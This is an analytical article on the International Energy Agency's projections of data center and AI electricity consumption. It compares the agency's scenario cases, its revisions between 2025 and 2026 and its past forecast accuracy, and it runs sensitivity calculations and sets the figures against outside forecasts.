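In the April 2025 version of the Lift-Off Case, the IEA assumes that companies and the public adopt AI faster than in the Base Case, supply chains hold up better, and developers are more flexible about where they put data centers and how they power and run them. The case needs both stronger demand and easier supply, because extra demand can't add servers that nobody can build or connect. In this version, consumption passes 1,700 TWh in 2035, about 4.4% of the world's electricity use.

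The High Efficiency Case meets the same demand as the Base Case with less electricity, under similar constraints on construction. In this case, data centers use around 970 TWh in 2035, or 2.6% of world electricity demand. In April 2026 the IEA named some ways to reduce data centers' electricity use, such as using smaller models where they are good enough and doing more computing on or near devices such as cars and factory machines. The second method partly moves electricity use out of the data center total, since the devices need power too.

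In the Headwinds Case, AI spreads more slowly than expected, while local bottlenecks and a tight supply chain delay construction. The amount of computing equipment grows until 2030 and then levels off. Consumption settles at around 700 TWh, less than 2% of world demand in 2035. In the 2026 version, companies also struggle to make money from AI and so invest less. The IEA says higher interest rates and trade restrictions could also push consumption toward this case.

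| Case | 2030, April 2025 report | 2030, April 2026 report | 2035, April 2025 report | 2035, April 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | About 1,250 TWh (estimate) | 1,008 TWh | Over 1,700 TWh | 1,637 TWh |
| Base Case | 945 TWh | 945 TWh | About 1,170 TWh (estimate) | 1,193 TWh |
| High Efficiency | – | 868 TWh | About 970 TWh | 1,013 TWh |
| Headwinds | About 700 TWh (estimate) | 833 TWh | About 700 TWh | 942 TWh |

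The estimates in the table come from other statements by the agency. The IEA wrote in 2026 that consumption in the original Lift-Off Case tripled by 2030, and three times 415 TWh is 1,245 TWh. As a check, the 233 GW of computing equipment in that case would use 1,265 TWh at the Base Case's average use per gigawatt. Consumption in Headwinds reached its plateau of 700 TWh around 2030. The Base Case figure for 2035 follows from the IEA's statement that Lift-Off was around 45% higher:

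1,700 ÷ 1.45 ≈ 1,170 TWh

*Energy supply for AI*, another chapter of the IEA's April 2025 report, gives 2035 figures of about 1,100 TWh for High Efficiency and 790 TWh for Headwinds. These figures measure the electricity that power plants generate for data centers, which is about 13% more than the data centers consume, and are easy to mistake for the consumption figures.

### How each case reaches its result

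The April 2026 data tables break each case into the parts of the model's formula:

| Case, 2030 | Computing equipment | Average load | PUE | Electricity use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 185 GW | 48% | 1.29 | 1,008 TWh |
| Base Case | 174 GW | 48% | 1.29 | 945 TWh |
| High Efficiency | 164 GW | 48% | 1.24 | 868 TWh |
| Headwinds | 148 GW | 48% | 1.33 | 833 TWh |

Lift-Off is the simplest case, adding 11 GW of computing equipment and leaving everything else nearly the same. The November revision would require the same amount of extra equipment, as calculated in the section on AI chips.

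Data centers use 77 TWh less electricity in 2030 in the High Efficiency Case than in the Base Case. About 44 TWh of the saving comes from computing equipment using less electricity and 33 TWh from a lower PUE. Enterprise data centers use 107 TWh instead of 213, while hyperscale and colocation facilities use slightly more than in the Base Case. By 2035, enterprise data centers use 37 TWh instead of 234.

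Businesses in this case appear to close their own inefficient server rooms and move the work to large providers. This is an inference from the tables, since the IEA's description of the case doesn't mention such a move. If it is right, the case has less to do with AI than its name suggests. More efficient models and chips may well save electricity in the large facilities where most AI runs, but those savings are smaller than the electricity needed for the work that moves in.

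All four cases use an average load of 48% in 2030, although a load of about 51% would raise the Base Case figure by as much as Lift-Off does. The cases therefore leave out one of the larger uncertainties in the projection.

### The range became much narrower

In April 2025 the cases for 2030 ran from about 700 to about 1,250 TWh, a range of 550 TWh. A year later they ran from 833 to 1,008 TWh, a range of 175 TWh. The range shrank by two thirds, and the passage of time explains only some of that. One of the six years of projected growth had passed, which might reduce the range by a sixth or so.

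The IEA cut Lift-Off, the top of its range, because it thought bottlenecks were making "more aggressive near-term scenarios" less likely. The tables also show a significant upward revision to Headwinds, although the currentclimatedp newsletter described the Lift-Off cut as the only significant revision in the April 2026 report. Projected consumption in Headwinds rose by about 130 TWh for 2030 and by about 240 TWh, or a third, for 2035. It now grows by 2.5% a year after 2030 instead of levelling off.

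That is hard to reconcile with the IEA's statement that Headwinds and High Efficiency "remain largely unchanged". The description fits High Efficiency, whose 2035 figure rose by only 4%. The IEA says both cases depart from the Base Case later than before, which would explain a higher Headwinds figure for 2030 but doesn't obviously explain the even larger rise in its 2035 figure.

The two changes also shifted the balance of risks around the Base Case from the high side to the low side. In April 2025, Lift-Off was about 305 TWh above the Base Case in 2030 and Headwinds about 245 TWh below it. In April 2026, Lift-Off was 63 TWh above and Headwinds 112 TWh below. The IEA left its central figure unchanged and concluded that an overestimate was more likely to be large than an underestimate, but the next figure it published was higher.

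### The November figure and the old high case

The November revision equals a tenth of the April 2025 range but almost a third of the April 2026 range. It covers 55 of the 63 TWh that separated the Base Case from Lift-Off in April 2026.

This doesn't show that the IEA has adopted its Lift-Off assumptions, because the framework changed and the November figure could be as low as 950 TWh if the agency rounded it to the nearest hundred. But if the figure is close to 1,000 TWh and the two frameworks are comparable, the IEA's main policy scenario in November matched what the agency had considered a strong outcome in April. This would suggest that the April range was too narrow at the top. The IEA had good reasons to lower Lift-Off, since memory and grid connections were scarce, but 7% was a thin margin for everything that could go better than expected over nearly five years.

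It is unknown whether the November Outlook updates the three cases. Press coverage, including Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), gives a data center figure only for the Stated Policies Scenario. The IEA wrote in April that the Outlook's modeling already includes data centers' effects on electricity demand, so the other scenarios must contain some data center figures too.

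Even if those figures differ, they would be a poor substitute for the sensitivity cases. The scenarios differ in government energy policy, so comparing them would show little about what happens if investors lose interest in AI or memory factories open early.

### Why the cases are not limits or probabilities

The IEA doesn't assign a probability to any of the cases. Each describes a consistent way events might unfold, and the agency modeled the consumption that would result. A reader therefore can't conclude that consumption has, say, a 90% chance of falling between 833 and 1,008 TWh, or that the Base Case is more likely than the other three combined.

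Consumption in 2030 could also fall outside the range of the IEA's cases. Even the Headwinds Case has it growing from 485 TWh in 2025 to 833 TWh in 2030, or 11.4% a year. That is close to the 12% annual growth in the five years before the IEA's first report, a period that included the start of the AI boom. A collapse in AI investment would lead to a much lower figure. For example, growth of 7.6% a year from 2025 would bring consumption to 700 TWh in 2030, the same as in the original Headwinds Case.

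The IEA also didn't run every combination. Slow AI adoption and rapid efficiency gains could occur together. If the proportional saving in High Efficiency applied to Headwinds, the result would be well below the published range:

833 × (868 ÷ 945) ≈ 765 TWh

Lift-Off, the high case, assumes that PUE improves as fast as in the Base Case. If PUE instead stayed at its 2025 average of 1.38, Lift-Off's 2030 total would be about 1,080 TWh with the same computing equipment.

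### Beyond 2030

In April 2026 the IEA became more cautious about very fast growth before 2030 but said an "even higher upside case" was possible after 2030. It reasoned that companies' investment in factories for chips and energy equipment should relieve the shortages, and that energy-intensive uses of AI are spreading quickly.

The agency did not put a number on this higher case. Its published Lift-Off figure for 2035 fell from over 1,700 to 1,637 TWh, and more of the growth now comes after 2030. Consumption rose by about 450 TWh between 2030 and 2035 in the original Lift-Off Case. In the new version it rises by 629 TWh, or 10.2% a year, which offsets most of the reduction in the first five years.

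In the Base Case, by contrast, growth in data centers' electricity use drops from about 14% a year before 2030 to 4.8% afterward, and the annual increase falls from 92 to 50 TWh. This slowdown is a little odd because the IEA expects physical constraints to relax over time. If electricity use kept rising by 92 TWh a year, it would reach about 1,405 TWh in 2035, over 200 TWh more than in the Base Case. Growth may slow because companies will have installed most of the equipment they want, or because efficiency gains will catch up with rising demand for computing. The IEA calls all its 2035 figures exploratory.

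The November revision provides little guidance on 2035. If consumption is 1,000 TWh in 2030, it would reach about 1,260 TWh in 2035 at the Base Case's post-2030 growth rate, and about 1,620 TWh at Lift-Off's.

### Testing one assumption at a time

Most of the sensitivity cases change several assumptions at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. The calculations below, which are not the IEA's, change one assumption at a time. They start from the IEA's April 2026 Base Case because coverage of the November Outlook doesn't break down the new total.

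**Growth of AI-focused data centers.** An exact tripling, from 155 TWh in 2025 to 465 TWh in 2030, means growth of 24.6% a year. With slower or faster growth, the 2030 figure would be:

155 × 1.20⁵ ≈ 386 TWh

155 × 1.30⁵ ≈ 576 TWh

If these data centers used 155 TWh in 2025, the 2030 total would be 79 TWh lower with growth of 20% a year and 111 TWh higher with growth of 30%. If they used only 142 TWh, the lower of the two estimates derived earlier, the changes would be −112 and +62 TWh. All four changes are larger than the IEA's revision. The 190 TWh gap between the first two results is also wider than the entire range of the IEA's 2026 cases.

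Growth could well fall outside this range. If it stayed at 2025's rate of 50% for one more year and then ran at 24.6% for four years, the 2030 total would be 95 TWh higher.

Delaying every data center project by a year would remove only one year of growth from the 2030 figure, because a data center that opens in 2028 instead of 2027 still runs throughout 2030. Consumption in 2030 would equal the Base Case figure for 2029. The IEA's tables omit 2029, but the figure is 827 TWh if consumption grows by a constant percentage each year, or 853 TWh if it grows by a constant amount. The delay would therefore lower the 2030 figure by 92 to 118 TWh, about as much as the Headwinds Case does. If only half of the new capacity were late, the reduction would be half as large, which is close to the November revision.

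**Lower utilization.** Suppose that servers average 40% utilization instead of 50%. By the IEA's equation, with idle power at 35% of the maximum, they would draw 61% of their maximum power instead of 67.5%, a fall of 9.6%. Servers use about six sevenths of the electricity that goes to computing equipment. If cooling falls in proportion, the saving is:

945 × 6/7 × 9.6% ≈ 78 TWh

In the Base Case, computing equipment uses 732 TWh in 2030, so each 0.01 change in PUE changes data center consumption by about 7 TWh. Lowering PUE from 1.29 to 1.24, its value in the High Efficiency Case, would save 37 TWh. To cancel the November revision, PUE would have to fall to 1.22, which the Base Case reaches only around 2035. If PUE did not improve after 2025, consumption would be about 65 TWh higher.

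**Server lifetimes.** The April 2025 Base Case assumes that owners will keep servers longer. If they didn't, there would be about 20 fewer servers for every 160 in 2030. The servers removed would mostly be older machines that draw less power. If each drew as much as an average server did in 2024, removing them would cut the 2030 total by about 60 TWh. This is the roughest of the five estimates because the IEA doesn't publish the age of the servers in its model.

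The last column of the table reverses the first four tests. It gives the change that would be enough, by itself, to raise the 2030 figure from 945 to 1,000 TWh:

| Assumption | Base Case | Change tested | Effect on 2030 use | Change that alone adds 55 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth of AI-focused data centers | 24.6% | 20% | −79 TWh | 27.4% |
| | | 30% | +111 TWh | |
| Opening dates | As projected | One year later | −92 to −118 TWh | Five to seven months earlier |
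| Server utilization | 50% (illustration) | 40% | −78 TWh | 57% |
| PUE | 1.29 | 1.24 | −37 TWh | 1.37 |
| | | 1.38 | +65 TWh | |

The effects can't be ranked by size alone, because the steps are arbitrary and some are much more plausible than others. PUE is unlikely to stay at 1.38, because the newest large facilities have values near 1.1 and lower the average as they open. Growth in AI use is much less predictable, and a difference of three percentage points a year is small for an industry that grew by half in 2025. Few outsiders would notice if every opening date moved by six months. The assumptions about AI growth and opening dates could most easily have produced the revision, although the published figures don't establish that either one did.

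### Why the assumptions move together

Adding the individual effects gives misleading totals. Suppose AI-focused data centers grow by 20% a year, all construction is a year late, utilization drops by ten points and PUE improves to 1.24. With the larger estimate for the delay, the four losses add up to 312 TWh, which would leave 633 TWh in 2030. That figure is too low for several reasons.

The formula multiplies its parts together, so each saving applies to a total that the others have already reduced. Multiplying the four proportional changes gives 668 TWh.

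A larger error comes from counting the same missing servers twice. If AI-focused data centers all open a year late, they consume 373 TWh in 2030 instead of 465, which is equivalent to growth of 19.2% a year from 2025. A one-year delay and annual growth of 20% therefore describe nearly the same shortfall. Without the separate delay, the other three changes together give about 763 TWh.

Whether utilization should fall too depends on why growth is slow. If transformers and grid connections are late, companies have fewer servers than they want and will use them more heavily. Slower growth and the better PUE, with no drop in utilization, give about 832 TWh. If growth is slow because customers aren't buying AI services, utilization probably falls as well, at least until companies cut their orders. So the same growth rate can lead to totals almost 70 TWh apart.

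The average PUE also depends on how many AI servers companies install. In Headwinds it is 1.33, worse than the Base Case's 1.29, although no type of building becomes noticeably less efficient. Hyperscale facilities use 103 TWh less than in the Base Case and enterprise data centers use 42 TWh more, so a larger share of computing takes place in inefficient buildings. The smaller amount of computing would cut consumption by 138 TWh at the Base Case's PUE, but the worse average adds back 26 TWh. Faster growth of AI would tend to improve the average PUE, because more servers would be in new, efficient buildings.

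Where the grid connection limits how much computing equipment a data center can run, better cooling may not reduce electricity use. A data center with a 100 MW connection can run 77.5 MW of computing equipment at a PUE of 1.29 and 80.6 MW at a PUE of 1.24. An operator with customers waiting would install the extra servers and still draw 100 MW. The 37 TWh saving in the PUE test assumes that operators leave the spare power unused. That is reasonable for an enterprise data center with enough computing capacity, but much less so for an AI company in Northern Virginia.

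Server lifetimes involve a similar choice. Owners who retire old servers early may use the freed power and space for new AI servers. In that case, a shorter lifetime leaves the site's electricity use unchanged or raises it, whereas it falls in the test above.

The assumptions limit each other more on the high side. Growth of 30% a year would require about 23 GW more computing equipment in AI-focused data centers by 2030, at the load and PUE of hyperscale facilities that year. This is twice what Lift-Off adds, and Lift-Off already assumes that shortages ease. Companies would need memory, transformers and grid connections for this equipment all at once, and a shortage of any one is enough to slow growth. If the new total reflects more servers, the IEA must also have assumed that enough of all three would be available.

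## How the IEA's figures compare with past outcomes and other forecasts

With 2026 almost over, the IEA's January 2024 forecast of data center electricity use for the year looks about 13% to 15% too high, not counting cryptocurrency mining. The forecast growth rate may have been about right, because the IEA seems to have started from too high an estimate of use in 2022.

### What makes a test fair

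To compare a forecast with an outcome, both have to cover the same things, or the gap between them may come from definitions. They also need the same starting point. If a forecaster thinks data centers use 350 TWh when they actually use 300 TWh, and correctly predicts that use will double, the forecast will be 100 TWh too high. For a projection, the assumptions also have to come true. This hardly matters for the January 2024 figure, which is a forecast from the IEA's annual Electricity report.

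### The January 2024 forecast for 2026

The IEA estimated that data centers, AI and cryptocurrencies together used about 460 TWh in 2022. It expected them to use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a base case of just over 800 TWh, according to a long extract in *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024). Cryptocurrencies accounted for about 110 TWh of the 2022 total and 160 TWh of the base case for 2026. The agency's later model has no category for mining machines, so a fair comparison has to subtract them:

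| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 figures as published | 460 TWh | Just over 800 TWh (620 to 1,050) |
| Cryptocurrencies | 110 TWh | 160 TWh |
| Data centers alone | 350 TWh | About 640 TWh (460 to 890) |
| Later evidence | 240 to 340 TWh | 555 to 567 TWh (estimate) |

The estimate for 2026 starts from the 485 TWh that data centers used in 2025. Their use would rise to 555 TWh if it grew by 14%, the average rate in the April Base Case, or to 567 TWh if it grew by 17% again. To match the forecast, it would have to grow by 32% in 2026. Comparing 567 TWh with the published 800 TWh would make the IEA's figure appear 41% too high, about three times the real error.

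Subtracting 160 TWh from both ends of the range is an approximation, since that is the base-case figure for mining, but a restatement from July 2024 supports it. *Data centres' energy demand is increasing finds IEA* (Jones, 2024) reported that the agency expected data centers without mining to use 1.5% to 3% of the world's electricity in 2026. World demand should be about 29,600 TWh this year, based on the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, so that range comes to about 440 to 890 TWh.

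Data centers will probably use about 1.9% of the world's electricity in 2026, which is within the IEA's forecast range. The top of that range was twice the bottom, so this is only weak evidence that the IEA forecast well. Axios' *Heat, AI help spike global power demand* (2024) reports that the IEA acknowledged the uncertainty at the time and said it needed better data.

Much of the error in the base case probably comes from its starting point, the estimate for 2022. The World Energy Outlook of 2024 put data centers' use that year at 240 to 340 TWh, according to IIR's *World Energy Outlook 2024*, which is below the 350 TWh implied in January. The IEA had forecast that use would grow by a factor of 1.83 in four years. The actual factor, measured from the revised estimates, will be between 1.6 and 2.4. If data centers used about 305 TWh in 2022, the growth forecast was almost exactly right.

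In 2024 the IEA said that data center consumption could pass 1,000 TWh in 2026, roughly what Japan uses, and *Electricity 2024 analysis and forecast* (2024) repeated the figure. The November 2026 projection gives the same total for 2030, but this doesn't mean that the agency has pushed its forecast back by four years, because the earlier figure was near the top of a range and included cryptocurrency mining.

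### Errors by region and in AI

The IEA's regional forecasts for 2026 were much less accurate than its world total:

| Region | 2026, forecast in January 2024 | 2025, estimated in April 2026 | 2026, at the Base Case's average growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Almost 260 TWh | 224 TWh | 255 TWh |
| China | About 300 TWh | 117 TWh | 139 TWh |
| European Union | Almost 150 TWh | 72 TWh (all of Europe) | 79 TWh (all of Europe) |

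The IEA's forecast for the United States looks very accurate because its starting estimate was too high and its growth forecast too low, and the two errors canceled out. It estimated that US data centers used around 200 TWh in 2022, but its newer tables give only 154 TWh for 2023. It then forecast growth of 30% over four years, but use will probably have grown by about 65% in the three years since 2023.

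The forecast for China in 2026 is higher than the 277 TWh in the current Base Case for 2030. The IEA may have been counting more than data centers. It named 5G mobile networks as a source of growth in both China and the United States, but its current method excludes equipment such as 5G towers. The three regional forecasts also add up to 710 TWh, more than the 640 TWh forecast for the whole world excluding cryptocurrency mining. The Chinese and European forecasts therefore can't be assumed to cover the same equipment as the current figures, and their errors are weak evidence of how well the agency forecasts growth.

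AI's electricity use grew faster than the minimum the IEA forecast in January 2024. In that month's report, the agency estimated that the 100,000 AI servers Nvidia shipped in 2023 would use 7.3 TWh a year. It expected the AI industry's use to grow at least tenfold by 2026, which implies at least 73 TWh. AI-focused data centers used 142 to 155 TWh in 2025, according to the estimates above. That figure also includes older servers and the rest of each building's use. If accelerated servers used 70% of it, they used at least 99 TWh in 2025, which already exceeds the minimum for 2026.

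Each query turned out to need less electricity than the IEA had assumed. In January 2024 it assumed 2.9 Wh per ChatGPT request and calculated that adding AI to 9 billion daily searches would use almost 10 TWh a year. Its April 2026 figure for 10 billion daily searches was below 4 TWh a year. Yet the agency had, if anything, underestimated AI's total electricity use, which is a good reason not to forecast the total from per-query figures.

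If the November 2026 projection is also 13% to 15% too high, data centers would use 870 to 885 TWh in 2030. One earlier forecast is too little evidence to expect this. The IEA's projection for 2025 was close to its later estimate, so the agency may have a better starting point now than it had in 2024.

### Why some researchers distrust steep projections

People have overestimated computers' electricity use before. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the digital economy could be using half of the American grid's power within a decade, which would have been almost 2,000 TWh a year. Data centers worldwide used 194 TWh in 2010. Huber and Mills's forecast also covered personal computers and networks, but those account for only part of the gap.

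The 2010s are better evidence because researchers have studied them in detail. Eric Masanet, Arman Shehabi and three colleagues estimated in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020) that data centers' electricity use rose only 6% between 2010 and 2018, from 194 TWh to 205 TWh. Over the same period, the number of compute instances (virtual machines running on physical servers) grew to 6.5 times its 2010 level. If electricity use had grown as fast as the number of instances, it would have reached about 1,260 TWh.

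*Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) explains how this happened. Storage capacity grew 26-fold and internet traffic in data centers 11-fold, but the number of physical servers rose by 30%, because operators ran far more work on each one. The energy intensity of servers fell by a factor of four, and storage drives used almost ten times less energy per terabyte. PUE fell by a quarter. Altogether, the energy used per compute instance fell by around 20% a year.

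The 2020 paper criticizes "oft-cited yet simplistic analyses" of data centers' energy use. In Northwestern University's *Data centers use less energy than you think* (2020), Shehabi made a similar point about less detailed studies that had predicted rapid growth. Such studies go wrong by extrapolating demand for computing while underestimating how quickly the equipment improves.

Estimates differ on how flat the plateau was. For 2020, Masanet's group put data centers' use at 196 TWh and Ralph Hintemann of the Borderstep Institute put it at 400 TWh, according to *How much energy do data centers use?*. The IEA's figures imply about 270 TWh for that year. The gap between the first two estimates is almost four times as large as the November revision, even though they describe a past year. A team that got the level of use wrong in 2020 could still be right about the trend.

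### Whether AI has broken the pattern

The simplest reply to these researchers is that the plateau has already ended. In the IEA's tables, data centers' electricity consumption rose from 360 TWh in 2023 to 485 TWh in 2025. It grew about six times as much in 2025 alone as in the eight years from 2010 to 2018.

Operators can't repeat some of the earlier savings either. At the 2025 average PUE of 1.38, eliminating all electricity use for cooling and other support would cut data centers' total use by 28%, and two years of growth at the 2025 rate would cancel that saving. Putting several jobs on one underused server also helps less with AI chips, which are already busy much of the time.

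The world's stock of computing equipment is also growing much faster than it did in the 2010s. Its rated power rose 44% in two years, from 57 GW in 2023 to 82 GW in 2025. The number of servers, which is a different measure, rose 30% over a period four times as long in the 2010s.

Efficiency itself has not slowed down, however. A 20% yearly fall in energy per compute instance means 25% more computing from the same electricity, and the leading AI chips are improving by 30% to 40% a year. What has changed is the demand for computing, which grew by about 26% a year in the 2010s. If AI-focused data centers used 50% more electricity in 2025 and did 35% more computing with each kilowatt-hour, their computing roughly doubled in one year:

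1.50 × 1.35 ≈ 2.0

The real increase was probably smaller, because old chips stay in service and the fleet's average efficiency improves more slowly than that of the newest chips. But for electricity use to keep growing, AI computing must grow faster than efficiency improves. If growth in AI computing fell back to 26% a year and efficiency across the fleet kept improving by 35%, electricity use would shrink by about 7% a year.

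Masanet and colleagues wrote that if companies and governments kept pushing for efficiency, it could hold consumption roughly constant through the next doubling of computing after 2018. At the pace of the 2010s, that doubling would have taken about three years. The growth since 2023 is therefore compatible with their paper, which did not predict that consumption would stay flat indefinitely.

The IEA's model also draws on work by the researchers who documented the plateau. The *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024) provided many of the server lifetimes, power ratings and utilization rates that the agency uses, and all five researchers who wrote the 2020 paper worked on it.

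### Projections from outside the IEA

There are fewer independent global projections than the number of published figures suggests. *How much energy do data centers use?*, whose writer helped review 258 estimates from 46 publications between 2007 and 2021, concludes that only two research groups, Masanet's and Hintemann's, had credible global models. The IEA's model draws on the work of both, so agreement from either group today would be only partly independent confirmation.

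According to the January 2024 report, the State Grid Energy Research Institute, part of China's largest grid company, expected demand from Chinese data centers to double between 2020 and 2030, to 400 TWh. The IEA's Base Case has 277 TWh for China in 2030. The two almost certainly count different things, because the institute's projection implies 200 TWh in 2020, whereas the IEA puts China at only 84 TWh in 2023. The institute's projection also implies far slower growth, at 7% a year, compared with nearly 19% in the IEA's figures from 2023 to 2030.

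The research firm SemiAnalysis calculated in 2024 that data centers would use 4.5% of the world's energy generation by 2030, according to *Electricity 2024 analysis and forecast*. If "energy" here means electricity, that is at least 1,500 TWh, 50% more than the IEA's new figure. The IEA uses SemiAnalysis's data to check its server shipments, so both forecasts take the chip market into account. But SemiAnalysis is a commercial forecaster, and its percentage is quoted without the assumptions behind it, so it deserves less weight than a published model.

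PJM, the grid operator for part of the eastern United States, expected its summer peak demand to rise from 151 GW in 2024 to 178 GW in 2034, partly because of data centers. That peak includes all electricity use at the moment of highest demand in the year, so it can't be converted into data centers' annual consumption.

All three outside figures date from 2024 or earlier. They show how widely forecasters disagreed before the IEA built its current projections, but not whether others have since revised their projections in the same direction as the IEA.

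The IEA's Electricity series provides a newer comparison, although not an independent one. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that electricity use in the United States will rise by more than 420 TWh from 2025 to 2030, with data centers responsible for about half. That is roughly 210 TWh, very close to the 202 TWh projected in the April Base Case.

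### Could 1,000 TWh be too low?

SemiAnalysis's figure of 1,500 TWh is the clearest example of a much higher forecast. If all the additional electricity went to AI-focused data centers, their consumption would have to grow by about 46% a year until 2030, slightly less than the 50% growth in 2025. The figure is not absurd, since it roughly matches a continuation of recent growth.

AI's energy demand seems more likely to exceed the IEA's projection than to fall short of it. Companies plan to spend far more in 2026 than they did in 2025. The currentclimatedp newsletter argues that chatbot queries are an increasingly poor guide to AI's total energy demand, which makes forecasts less certain but doesn't support any particular total.

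However, the IEA places its own higher upside case after 2030, and the shortages behind that timing are hard to overcome. At the Base Case's load and PUE, 1,500 TWh would require about 277 GW of computing equipment, 195 GW more than in 2025. That means adding an average of 39 GW a year, but the memory industry can support at most about 25 GW of AI servers a year through 2027. Manufacturers would then have to add almost 50 GW a year from 2028 to 2030. More capable AI would let companies pay more for chips, but new memory factories would still take time to build.

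A smaller surprise is much more plausible. If AI-focused data centers kept growing by 50% a year through 2027 and then slowed to the Base Case's average rate, the world total would be about 1,155 TWh in 2030. The memory shortage would make even this difficult, but it would not require chip production to triple.

### Could it be too high?

Warnings against overinvestment from officials, including China's president, and growing caution among investors cast doubt on the projection. Many announced projects are also duplicates or will never open. According to currentclimatedp, only 5.6 GW of a proposed 70 GW of onsite power was under construction in April 2026.

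Duplicate applications are the weakest objection to the IEA's figure. The agency counts server shipments, so duplicates don't add to its total. A collapse in investment is a more serious problem because it could leave consumption below even the 833 TWh of the Headwinds Case.

If efficiency gains slowed growth as they did in the 2010s, data centers would consume about 645 TWh in 2030, more than a third below the November projection and well below Headwinds. This estimate assumes that consumption grows by 14% in both 2026 and 2027, while existing orders are filling data centers, and then by only 0.7% a year, as it did from 2010 to 2018. It applies the plateau Masanet and Koomey described to later years, but neither of them made this prediction in 2020.

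For a plateau by 2030, companies would have to stop expanding their fleets at about the time that new memory factories open and chips become easier to buy. In the 2010s, they could meet the growth in demand with only 30% more servers because many of their existing ones were underused. AI companies have less unused capacity. They could still get much more computing from the same electricity by replacing old chips with new ones, but they would probably keep many of the old chips running while customers were waiting. A plateau would therefore most likely require weak demand for AI as well as better chips.
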